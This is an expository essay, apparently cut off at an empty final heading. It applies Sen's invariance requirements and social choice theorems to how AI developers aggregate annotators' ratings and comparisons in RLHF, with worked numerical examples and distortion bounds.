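# Sen's informational basis and invariance requirements in aggregating human preferences for AI

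## What utility numbers mean: Sen's classification

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine the preferences or welfare of several people into one collective ranking of options. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen showed that the methods available depend on what the numbers describing people's welfare mean, and above all on whether anyone can compare them between people. The same issue arises when developers train AI models on the judgments of many people who disagree. Suppose that three annotators (people whom a developer pays to judge a model's answers) score three responses to one prompt from 0 to 100:

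| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| y | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| z | 10 | 45 | 40 |

The developer must decide which response to train the model to give. All three annotators rank z last, so the choice is between x and y. Response x has the higher total score (205 to 195) and the higher minimum score (55 to 50), but two of the three annotators prefer y. The case for x also depends heavily on annotator 1's score of 90, which might reflect an unusually strong preference or only a habit of using the ends of the scale.

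Developers face this choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards a reward learned from people's judgments of its responses. Those judgments can be ratings like the ones above, though developers more often collect comparisons between two responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators really disagree, fitting a single reward to their judgments involves deciding how to resolve their conflicts as well as estimation. Research on pluralistic alignment aims to make AI serve people whose values differ. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort its aims into covering the range of views people hold, following a specified perspective, and reproducing how common each answer is in a population. A system that must pick one response still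 needs a way to rank the possible responses.

### From rankings to numbers

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow founded modern social choice theory using only each person's ranking of the options. Sen (1999) recalls in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that economists had come to believe from the 1930s on, largely through Lionel Robbins, that comparing different people's utilities had no scientific basis. Arrow agreed, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His impossibility theorem shows that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, including that nobody is a dictator.

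Sen kept Arrow's question but replaced each person's ranking with a *utility function*, a set of numbers that represent how good each option is for that person. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier writers had studied only two extremes, in which welfare is either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. The framework in Sen's book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970, expanded 2017) also covers the cases in between. In this framework, a *profile* is the list of everyone's utility functions over the same options. The table of scores above is a profile if the scores measure utility. A *social welfare functional* is a rule that turns each profile into one collective ranking of the options.

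Unlike rankings, utility numbers can have features that mean nothing, and an aggregation rule can depend on those features. Every utility scale has an *origin* (where its zero lies) and a *unit* (how large one step is), and both may be conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that on annotators' rating scales, a response rated 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as one rated 1 out of 5.

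Sen's remedy is the *invariance requirement* that the collective ranking must not change when the numbers change in ways that carry no information. The *informational basis* is the set of comparisons that the numbers do support, within one person's scale and between people. Sen (1977) extended the idea well beyond utility scales in *On Weights and Measures*. Principles of justice and theories of rights also exclude some kinds of information, and one can study them by asking which changes in the facts do not affect their conclusions.

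The framework doesn't specify what the numbers measure, so someone has to decide that beforehand. For this reason, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, avoid the word "utility" and write of "evaluation functions", which could equally record a person's opportunities or access to basic goods. Annotators' scores are ambiguous in the same way. A score of 90 may mean that the response would help the annotator a great deal, or that the annotator thinks it is a good answer for people in general. Adding up the scores gives total welfare in the first case but pools opinions in the second.

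### Six invariance requirements

The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, stated six invariance requirements that have become the standard reference points. In the table below, $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility function, and each formula gives the functions that may replace it without changing the collective ranking. Every $\beta$ is positive and every $\varphi$ is strictly increasing. A subscript $i$ means the quantity may differ from person to person.

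| Requirement | Plain name | $u_i$ may become | Comparisons that the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON | Ordinal, non-comparable | $\varphi_i(u_i)$ | Which of two options is better for one person |
| CN | Cardinal, non-comparable | $\alpha_i + \beta_i u_i$ | The same, and which of two gains is larger for one person |
| IUM | Common origin, individual units | $\alpha + \beta_i u_i$ | No more than CN, despite the common origin |
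| IOU | Common unit, individual origins | $\alpha_i + \beta u_i$ | Which of two gains is larger, even between people; not who is better off |
| CO | Ordinal, level-comparable | $\varphi(u_i)$ | Who is better off; not by how much |
| CC | Cardinal, fully comparable | $\alpha + \beta u_i$ | Who is better off, and whose gain is larger |

Annotator 1's scores for z, y and x (10, 50 and 90) show the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility. They put y exactly halfway between z and x. Any change of origin and unit keeps y halfway, so its position is meaningful under CN. It has no meaning under ON, because scores of 10, 11 and 90 would express the same ranking.

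IOU is the requirement for *unit comparability*. Under it, it is meaningful to say that annotator 1 gains more from x instead of y than annotator 2 loses, but not that annotator 1 is better served than annotator 2. Most of the literature assumes that units are comparable. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives this assumption from a prior definition of what makes utilities comparable, but some profiles do not qualify.

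CC does not provide complete information about utilities. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, notes that adding the same constant to everyone's utility does not change any comparison of levels or gains, so a rule under CC cannot distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches. Likewise, a developer who assumes CC cannot let the ranking depend on whether all three responses are dreadful or all three are excellent. That would require a meaningful zero point. d'Aspremont and Gevers list eleven requirements in their 2001 chapter, and some of them hold the zero fixed, which also makes ratios of utilities meaningful.

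An invariance requirement is stronger when the utility numbers carry less information. It sorts profiles into classes whose members count as the same, and a social welfare functional must give every profile in a class the same ranking. When the numbers mean little, many profiles count as the same, so the classes are large. The 2001 chapter gives a way to count them. With $s$ options, $n$ people and no ties anywhere, ON leaves $(s!)^n$ classes and CO leaves $(ns)!$. For three annotators and three responses, that is 216 classes under ON and 362,880 under CO. A functional that satisfies ON can therefore respond to only 216 different situations, and it automatically satisfies the other five requirements. CC is the weakest of the six. IOU and CO both imply it, but neither implies the other.

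Roberts distinguishes two reasons for adopting a strong invariance requirement. The comparisons it rules out may be meaningless, or they may be meaningful but nobody has collected the data, in which case it makes sense to try to estimate them.

### Testing the scores

The developer can use these requirements to check whether the case for x depends on meaningful information in the scores. The test is to change the scores in a way that makes no meaningful difference under a given requirement and see whether the winner changes. If the winner changes even once, the rule violates the requirement, but one unchanged result isn't enough to show that the rule satisfies it.

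| Alteration | Sum (x, y) | Lowest score (x, y) | Empty under |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205, 195 | 55, 50 | – |
| Subtract 10 from annotator 3's scores | 195, 185 | 45, 50 | ON, CN, IUM, IOU |
| Halve annotator 1's scores | 160, 170 | 45, 25 | ON, CN, IUM |
| Compress all scores above 75, so that 90 becomes 76 | 191, 195 | 55, 50 | ON, CO |
| Convert all scores to a scale from 1 to 5 | 11.2, 10.8 | 3.2, 3.0 | All six |

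Subtracting 10 from annotator 3's scores amounts to assuming that this annotator is slightly more generous than the others on every response. The sum still favours x by 10 points, because both totals drop equally, but y now has the higher minimum. If the developer has no reason to think that the annotators' zeros coincide, x's higher minimum in the original scores is not a finding about the responses.

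If annotator 1 spreads scores twice as widely as the others for the same differences in quality, halving that annotator's scores corrects for it. Now y wins the sum, 170 to 160. x still has the higher minimum score, but halving annotator 3's scores instead would give y the higher minimum, 35 to 27.5. Both rules depend on some comparison between people.

The compression leaves scores up to 75 unchanged and shrinks the distance above 75 to a fifteenth. It applies to all three annotators, but only one score is high enough to change. All nine scores keep their order, so comparisons of who is better off stay the same, as do the minimums. But y now has the higher sum, 195 to 191. Adding up scores therefore requires a step near the top of the scale to be worth as much as a step in the middle, and a developer who trusts only the order of the scores cannot assume that.

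The majority preference for y stays the same under every alteration in the table, because none of them changes any annotator's own ranking. On other profiles majority voting produces a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Because it does not always produce a ranking, it is not a social welfare functional on the full range of profiles. Arrow's theorem shows that other rules that use only rankings also fail to meet all of his conditions for an acceptable rule. Acceptable rules exist once levels or units are comparable, and d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 which ones remain acceptable under several of the requirements.

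### Why six requirements become four

Two of the six are redundant. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that a functional satisfies IUM if and only if it satisfies CN. Everyone shares an origin under IUM, but this adds nothing to CN because the shared origin can move. Their proof combines two permitted changes, illustrated here with the annotators' scores. The first step divides the scores of annotators 1 and 2 by 20 and those of annotator 3 by 10, then adds 1 to everybody's. The second multiplies the results by 20, 20 and 10 respectively, then subtracts 20 from everybody's. Both steps respect IUM because the amount added or subtracted is the same for all. Annotators 1 and 2 end up with their original scores, while annotator 3's 55 becomes 6.5 and then 45. Together, the two steps move only annotator 3's origin, which a truly common origin would have ruled out.

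The argument needs a functional that accepts every possible profile, including the odd-looking one used halfway through, and a zero that is free to move. If all annotators agree that zero stands for something definite, such as a useless response, and only the units are arbitrary, the argument fails and the shared zero carries information. d'Aspremont and Gevers credit Avinash Dixit with the related observation that undoing an IUM change may require a different shift for each person, so the formula divides profiles into separate groups of equivalents only if we allow chains of such changes.

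CN and ON also coincide once the functional satisfies *independence*, which means that the collective ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. Sen's explanation is that comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three options, as when annotator 1 puts y halfway between z and x, and independence excludes the third option from the decision. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof, which uses the fact that a straight line can pass through any two points. For example, the compression above turned annotator 1's 90 and 50 into 76 and 50. Multiplying by 0.65 and adding 17.5 does the same to those two scores. It also moves z from 10 to 24, but z doesn't affect the choice between x and y. So for any pair of options, any change to the numbers that makes no difference under ON also makes none under CN.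 Knowing how strongly each annotator feels, on a private scale, therefore adds nothing to knowing each annotator's ranking.

That leaves ON, IOU, CO and CC, under which a unit is either common or completely arbitrary. Our knowledge is usually somewhere in between, which is the partial comparability Sen wrote about in 1970. In his Nobel lecture, Sen illustrates it with the burning of Rome. We can be sure that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match up their utilities exactly.

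The annotators' scores allow the same kind of reasoning. Annotator 1 scores x 40 points above y, while annotators 2 and 3 each score it 15 points below y. If annotators 2 and 3 use the same unit, x has a higher total than y whenever one of annotator 1's points is worth more than three quarters of one of theirs. A developer who is confident that this ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25 can rank x first without knowing its exact value. If the range is 0.5 to 2, the totals don't determine the order of x and y, only that both rank above z.

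## Which aggregation rules each kind of information allows

The main theorems about social welfare functionals combine an invariance requirement with a few conditions that a fair rule should meet, and identify the rules that satisfy them all. Besides independence, the usual conditions are strong Pareto and anonymity. *Strong Pareto* means that x ranks at least as high as y if everyone is at least as well off with x, and strictly higher if someone is also better off. *Anonymity* means that swapping people's names doesn't change the ranking, so no annotator counts for more because of who they are.

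d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if a functional accepts every possible profile, independence and strong Pareto together make the ranking of two options depend only on the two lists of utilities. In the example of the three annotators, response x becomes the list (90, 60, 55) and response y becomes (50, 75, 70). A rule is then just a way of ranking lists of numbers. Anonymity adds that two lists tie if they contain the same numbers in a different order.

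### Without comparisons between people

If utilities are ordinal and non-comparable (ON), no rule meets all three conditions, as an example with two people shows. The lists (5, 1) and (1, 5) contain the same numbers, so they tie. Person 1 prefers the first list and person 2 prefers the second. Under ON, a rule can use only this disagreement, so any other two lists that divide the two people in this way must also tie. Therefore (5, 1) and (6, 1) both tie with (2, 4), and so with each other. This violates strong Pareto, because person 1 is better off with (6, 1) and person 2 is no worse off. The argument still holds if we add people who are indifferent.

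Without anonymity, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking follows one fixed person's preferences whatever the others want. If that person is indifferent, strong Pareto requires someone else's preference to count, so a second fixed person decides, then a third if the second is also indifferent, and so on. In their later survey chapter, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive this version of Arrow's theorem in two steps. They first show that when origins are arbitrary, the ranking must follow some weighted sum of utilities whenever the weighted sums differ. They then use the arbitrariness of units. Suppose annotator 1 gains 40 points from x instead of y, annotators 2 and 3 lose 15 each, and the weights favour x. Multiplying the scores of annotators 2 and 3 by any positive number must not change the ranking, but a large enough number would reverse it unless both have a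 weight of zero. If the weights favour y instead, the same reasoning gives annotator 1 a weight of zero, and a disagreement between the other two then does the same to one of them.

This derivation only shifts and multiplies scores, which is also permitted when utilities are cardinal but non-comparable (CN). Measuring each person's utility more precisely therefore doesn't help, as Sen proved in 1970. Under independence, the ranking of two options can depend only on the utilities of those two options, so each person has one gain and no second gain to compare it with.

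### A common unit leads to the sum

d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that under IOU (a common unit but individual origins), the utilitarian rule, which ranks options by the sum of utilities, is the only one that satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. They adapted the proof from work by the mathematician John Milnor on decisions under uncertainty. It can be followed on the lists (5, 1) and (2, 4), which both add up to 6:

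| Step | First list | Second list | Why the ranking stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 1) | (2, 4) | – |
| Sort each list | (1, 5) | (2, 4) | Anonymity |
| Subtract the smaller number in each position (1 and 4) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | IOU |
| Sort again | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Anonymity |
| Subtract again (0 and 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | IOU |

The subtractions respect IOU because each position loses the same amount in both lists, which only moves that person's origin. The two lists end up identical, so they tie, and the original lists must tie as well. The procedure works for any two lists with the same total, since every subtraction lowers both totals equally.

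If the totals differ, strong Pareto completes the proof. For example, subtracting half a point from each number in (5, 1) gives (4.5, 0.5), which has the same total as (2, 3) and so ties with it. Both people are better off under (5, 1) than under (4.5, 0.5), so by strong Pareto (5, 1) ranks above (4.5, 0.5), and therefore above (2, 3).

The proof only shifts origins and never changes the unit, so it would work just as well if the unit had an absolute meaning, like a metre. The common unit makes the sum meaningful, but the arbitrary origins exclude every other rule. A developer who uses this theorem to justify adding up scores must therefore hold both that a point is worth the same to every annotator and that levels are meaningless or irrelevant. Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, finds ignoring levels hard to defend on ethical grounds, since it is unclear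 why differences in utility should matter if levels do not. Utilitarians can still favour equal incomes, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but they don't object to unequal utilities as such.

Without anonymity, weighted sums are also available. For example, a developer could count doctors' scores twice on medical questions.

### Comparable levels lead to leximin

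When utility levels can be compared but gains cannot (CO), an aggregation rule need not favour the worst-off. Blackorby and Bossert report that anonymity, continuity (small changes in utility don't cause jumps in the ranking) and a weaker Pareto condition leave every rule that ranks options by the utility at one fixed position, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. Ranking by the lowest score puts x first, 55 to 50, while ranking by the median puts y first, 70 to 60.

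D'Aspremont and Gevers start with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, then add two conditions to reach a single rule. *Separability* means that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking, however well or badly off they are. *Minimal equity* excludes leximax, the rule that gives priority to the best-off. The only rule left is leximin, which ranks options by the worst-off person's utility, breaking ties by the next worst-off person's, and so on.

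The key step in the proof concerns two people who disagree while everyone else is indifferent. Suppose the choice is between (11, 12) and (10, 90), so that person 1 is worse off either way. Only the order of the four numbers matters under CO, and the numbers in (40, 50) and (10, 51) have the same order. A rule must therefore treat a gain of 1 for the worse-off person and a loss of 78 for the other exactly as it treats a gain of 30 and a loss of 1. Either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this kind or the better-off person does. They can't always tie, because if (11, 12) tied with (10, 90), then so would (10.5, 12), and strong Pareto ranks (11, 12) above (10.5, 12). Separability ensures that the winner doesn't depend on how well off the indifferent people are, and minimal equity ensures that the winner is the worse-off person.

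Leximin can impose large losses on everyone else for a small gain to the worst-off person. Suppose that 999 annotators score response A at 100 and response B at 22, while the last annotator scores A at 20 and B at 21. Leximin ranks B first, although its total is 21,999 against A's 99,920. This follows from applying the two-person result 999 times. At each step, one annotator drops from 100 to 22 and the worst-off annotator gains a 999th of a point. The worst-off annotator's preference prevails at every step, and therefore overall. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to Arrow's dictatorship, with the power attached to a rank instead of a named person.

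Leximin needs only the order of the scores, but d'Aspremont and Gevers think this is not a real advantage once we allow comparisons between people. Fleurbaey objects more generally to choosing a rule to suit the available data. A utilitarian planner who can find out who is better off, but not by how much, should look for better data rather than become an egalitarian. Likewise, if a developer's ratings support only comparisons of levels, that is not a reason to let the least satisfied annotator decide.

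### Full comparability allows both

When both levels and gains are comparable (CC), the sum and leximin are both meaningful. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, with at least three people, the same conditions as in the leximin theorem leave only leximin and rules that rank options by the sum whenever the totals differ. Their theorem requires at least three people because with only two, separability follows from strong Pareto and adds no further restriction.

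Continuity excludes leximin. Leximin ranks (x, 2) above (1, 100) whenever x is greater than 1, however slightly, but ranks it below (1, 100) when x equals 1. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the utilitarian rule.

Any compromise between the sum and leximin violates separability. A natural compromise is to weight scores by rank, for example by counting the lowest score three times, the middle one twice and the highest once. Suppose two annotators give one response scores of 50 and 80 and another response scores of 40 and 98, and a third annotator is indifferent between the responses. If the third annotator gives both responses 0, the first response wins, 180 to 178. If the third annotator gives both 100, the second wins, 416 to 410. The indifferent annotator's score changes the outcome because it changes the ranks of the other two scores,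 and therefore their weights.

Full comparability also limits how a rule can respond to inequality. In an example from Roberts, a rule treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Changing the unit while keeping 10 fixed turns (8, 14) into (9, 12) or (6, 18), so these must also be as good as (10, 10). The better-off person therefore has to gain 2 for every 1 the other loses, and under CC the rule can't require a larger gain as the gap widens.

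### A meaningful zero leads to the Nash rule

If the zero has a fixed meaning, a rule doesn't need a common unit. Suppose everyone's utility is positive and each person's unit is arbitrary. In their survey chapter, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity then leave only the Nash rule, which ranks options by the product of people's utilities measured from that zero. The proof takes logarithms of the utilities. Multiplying a utility by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so arbitrary units become arbitrary origins. The rule must add up the logarithms, for the same reason as under IOU, and a sum of logarithms gives the same ranking as a product of utilities.

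The Nash rule compares proportional gains, so doubling one person's gain over the baseline makes up for halving another's. If the baseline is response z, annotator 1 gains 80 from x and 40 from y, while annotators 2 and 3 each gain 15 from x and 30 from y. The product is 18,000 for x and 36,000 for y, so y wins. Halving annotator 1's scores would halve both products and leave the ranking the same. Changing the baseline, however, can change the ranking. If gains are measured from a score of 0 instead of from z, the products are 297,000 for x and 262,500 for y, so x wins. The rule also doesn't rank options that leave anyone at or below the baseline.

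Using a third response z as the baseline makes the ranking of x and y depend on the scores for z. Independence rules this out unless zero is defined before anyone considers the options. Normalized sums, which rescale each person's numbers before adding them, avoid the impossibility by relaxing independence in a similar way.

The table below applies the theorems to the annotators' scores. Every row assumes independence, strong Pareto and anonymity.

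| Information | Further conditions | Rules left | x or y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons between people (ON, CN) | – | None | – |
| Common unit (IOU) | – | Sum | x |
| Comparable levels (CO) | Separability, minimal equity | Leximin | x |
| Both (CC) | Separability, minimal equity, at least three people | Sum (ties may be broken differently) or leximin | x |
| Fixed zero, individual units | Continuity, positive utilities | Nash rule | x if zero is a score of 0, y if it is the score for z |

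### Changes of scale and changes in well-being

The utilities in a profile can change because people's lives change or because the measurement scale changes. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that Sen's framework does not distinguish between these two cases and therefore excludes some reasonable rules. In their example, two people have utilities of (40, 70) under option a and (50, 50) under option b. Society regards 25 as the minimum acceptable level. It ranks options by the sum of utilities if everyone reaches that level under both options, and by the worst-off person's utility otherwise. Here everyone does, so society ranks a above b, with a sum of 110 against 100.

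Suppose that everyone's well-being actually falls by half, to (20, 35) under a and (25, 25) under b. Person 1 is now below the minimum under a, so b ranks first. If statisticians then switch to a unit half the size, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). Changing the unit doesn't change anyone's well-being, so b should still rank first. But independence requires the original ranking, because the numbers are the same as at the start.

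Morreau and Weymark propose recording the scale along with the numbers. Independence then applies only to profiles on the same scale, and invariance only when the scale and the numbers change together. This greatly weakens the theorems, because invariance now determines only how a ranking on one scale translates to another. On any given scale, a developer may use any rule that meets the other conditions. Developers no longer have to sum utilities that share a common unit, and even ordinal, non-comparable utilities no longer lead to dictatorship.

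Sen had noticed the ambiguity in 1977, but argued that welfare has no natural unit, so the invariance requirement has to cover both interpretations. Defenders of the framework can add that the minimum acceptable level is information about utility, so someone who knows that level should not adopt an invariance requirement that discards it. Roberts likewise treats comparisons with an independent norm as a richer informational basis. The original theorems still hold for numbers without such reference points.

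Whether annotators' scores have reference points depends on their instructions. If the instructions define 25 as the lowest score for an acceptable response, a developer can use a rule with a threshold. If the instructions only specify a range from 0 to 100, a low score could come from either a bad response or a strict annotator.

### Rights and other facts besides utility

Suppose an aggregation rule satisfies independence and strong Pareto and ranks response x above response y. If the annotators give response p the same scores as x and response q the same scores as y, the rule must also rank p above q, even if p reveals a stranger's home address and q does not. Economists call this property *welfarism*, meaning that the ranking depends only on the options' utilities. Sen rejects welfarism, arguing that rights matter in themselves and that assessments of justice should consider people's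 capabilities, or what they are actually able to do and be. A disabled person, for example, may need more resources than others to have the same opportunities.

Fleurbaey extends the informational basis to cover such facts, along with personal responsibility and the limits on what is feasible. He also reinterprets Arrow's theorem as showing that no reasonable rule can simultaneously ignore everything about utilities except people's preferences, ignore utilities for infeasible options, and ignore which options are feasible. Comparing utilities between people is therefore only one way to avoid Arrow's impossibility. The theory of fair allocation offers another. Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002), in *The Informational Basis of the Theory of Fair Allocation*, attribute its success to the broader information it uses.

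Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) defend welfarism in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* by counting liberty and autonomy as parts of well-being. They also suggest that capabilities could go into an index of each person's advantage, which the usual rules can then aggregate. Blackorby and Bossert add that ranking one option above another when it is better for nobody risks being an empty gesture. This defense works only if the profile includes everyone affected. The stranger whose address appears in p is not an annotator, so the annotators' scores may not reflect the harm to the stranger at all.

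Roberts shows that it is difficult for a developer to weigh rights directly against utility. Even without the Pareto principle, a rule can't combine utility with other information unless levels of utility are comparable, and if only levels are comparable, it can't give each consideration an independent weight. It is simpler to exclude responses that violate someone's rights and then rank the rest by utility, though this gives rights absolute priority.

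Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that aggregate preferences are the right target for AI. They argue that the preferences developers collect may not reflect welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that developers often mistake judgments about one particular norm for people's overall preferences. They would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on. Such standards could forbid revealing a stranger's address even if annotators scored that response highly. But if the parties can't agree and settle the matter by ranking the proposed standards, they still need an aggregation rule.

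## What comparisons, ratings and payments reveal

The informational basis a developer can claim depends on how annotators gave their feedback and what the developer is willing to assume about them.

| Feedback | Assumption about people | Informational basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled anonymous comparisons | – | None of the six: individual rankings are missing |
| Comparisons traced to each person | Everyone's choices are equally noisy | IOU |
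| Comparisons traced to each person | Noise differs by unknown amounts | CN |
| Ratings | Everyone uses the scale in the same way | CC |
| Ratings | Each person has a private, evenly spaced scale | CN |
| Payments | A dollar is worth the same to everyone | IOU |
| Payments | A dollar's worth differs by unknown amounts | CN |

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

In a typical comparison, an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit a reward to them with the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that the chance of preferring response x to response y is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

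$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma(r(x) - r(y)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 2, the option with the higher reward has an 88% chance, and if they differ by 4, it has a 98% chance. The fitted rewards are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable.

When annotators disagree, a single reward function generally can't reproduce all the pooled percentages. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best-fitting reward ranks responses by *Borda count*, assuming unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each response. A response's Borda count, named after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda, is its win rate against a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, because otherwise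 raising or lowering that response's reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so responses that win more often get higher rewards.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by total utility. Suppose that the three annotators from the first section choose according to their scores, and that 10 points make one unit of reward. In the pooled data, y beats x 55% of the time, x beats z 88%, and y beats z 96%. Against a random alternative, y wins 76% of its comparisons and x wins 66%, so y gets the higher reward, although x has the higher total score. If the scores stay the same but choices are much noisier, with 100 points to one unit of reward, x wins 54.8% and y wins 53.7%, so x gets the higher reward.

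The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps in utility and flattens for large ones, so once an annotator picks x almost every time, an even stronger preference adds almost nothing to x's win rate. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, for one standard distribution of data, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's utilities that gives the least weight to those whose choices are most predictable. People who care a great deal about the outcome are often in this group.

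The Borda count also violates independence, because it depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with two equally common types of people and three responses. The first type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the second response also has a higher Borda count than the first. At 4%, the first has the higher count. More data would not help, since the result already assumes an unlimited amount.

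### Why the average utility is not recoverable

A different fitting method could avoid the Borda count, but no method can recover average utility from pooled comparisons in general. Consider two populations choosing between x and y:

| Population | Chance of choosing x | Pooled share for x | Average gap in favour of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One third prefer x by 4 | 98.2% | 50% | 0.63 |
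| Two thirds prefer y by 1.05 | 25.9% | | |

The last two rows describe a single population. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, this population's data look exactly like the indifferent population's, however many people take part. A developer who wants to maximise average utility should choose x for this population but has no reason to prefer x for the indifferent one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how costly this can be. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers x to y with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, so a larger $\beta$ means less noisy choices. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a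 distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10. When $\beta$ is 5, people choose the best possible response over the worst 99.3% of the time, yet no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average utility. Noisier choices allow a better guarantee because choice probabilities stay on the straighter part of the curve, where win rates reflect the strength of preferences.

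The proof uses a population in which a small minority has a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest. The majority has a utility of 0 for the special response and a very small positive utility for each of the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50. The special response has a much higher average utility than the others, but the data don't distinguish it from them.

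*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee by looking for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when $\beta$ is 5, and at least roughly $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

RLHF can do far worse when the trained model must stay close to the original one, as it usually must. Suppose that most comparisons involve a popular response c, which the original model almost never gives, so training in effect chooses between two other responses, a and b. A tiny minority loves b, while the majority slightly prefers a. Both usually lose to c, but the minority's strong preference can make b beat c slightly more often than a does. RLHF then favours b, although a has a much higher average utility. In examples like this,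 distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$.

The example depends on annotators comparing responses very different from those the original model gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses match the model's own. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies this mismatch for a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is therefore a reason to be careful about where the compared responses come from, not a measure of how RLHF typically performs.

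All these bounds assume that utilities run from 0 to 1. A ratio of average utilities is meaningful only if the zero point is. Averages of 0.2 and 0.1 have a ratio of 2, but adding 1 to everyone's utility reduces it to 1.09. The range also caps how much anyone can gain or lose. Without a cap, the loss is unlimited. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people prefer one option by 1, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by a larger amount. If that amount is 10, the first option wins 51% of comparisons, although its average utility is lower by 2.3. It still wins 51% if the amount is 1,000. The bounds therefore assume that utilities are fully comparable, and show how much a developer loses by seeing only anonymous choices.

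An assumption about how people differ can make up for some of the missing information. Aouad and colleagues prove that if individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, the majority in each pair prefers the response with the higher average utility. They propose fitting rewards to which response the majority prefers, instead of to the size of the majority. In simulations that were based on real people's preferences and did not impose symmetry, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But a small group with intense preferences, like the third of the population in the table above, breaks the symmetry.

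### Comparisons traced to each person

If the dataset records who made each choice, and each person makes many, the developer can fit a separate reward function for each person or type of person. The 50–50 split is then no longer a problem, because the developer can identify the third who strongly prefer x as a group.

Even perfect data of this kind determine each reward function only up to an additive constant. Choices depend on differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of one type's rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged. Shirali and colleagues ask which ways of combining the types' rewards still give a definite ranking. Suppose that type A assigns rewards of 1 to response p and 3 to response q, while type B assigns 5 and 2:

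| | Rewards for p (A, B) | Rewards for q (A, B) | Lowest reward favours | Product favours | Sum favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 5 | 3, 2 | q | q | p |
| Add 5 to A's rewards | 6, 5 | 8, 2 | p | p | p |

Both rows fit the same choices, so rankings by the lowest reward or by the product of rewards depend on an arbitrary constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. They recommend equal weights because counting some people more than others would need a strong justification.

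This is the 1977 utilitarian theorem in another setting. Adding a separate constant to each type's rewards is exactly the change that IOU permits, and anonymity would make the weights equal. Independence also holds, because the combined reward of a response may depend only on the types' rewards for that response. The Borda count avoids the result because its score for a response also depends on other responses. But levels are missing here only because nobody has asked about them, so a developer who wants to help the worst-served group can still collect them.

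Using traced comparisons can require extra data or training. Shirali and colleagues find that a second comparison from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward first. If every type of person judges every pair, an exact correction is possible, but it can use only the pairs on which all types agree. To use all the data and still reach the right answer, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type.

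### Choice noise as the unit

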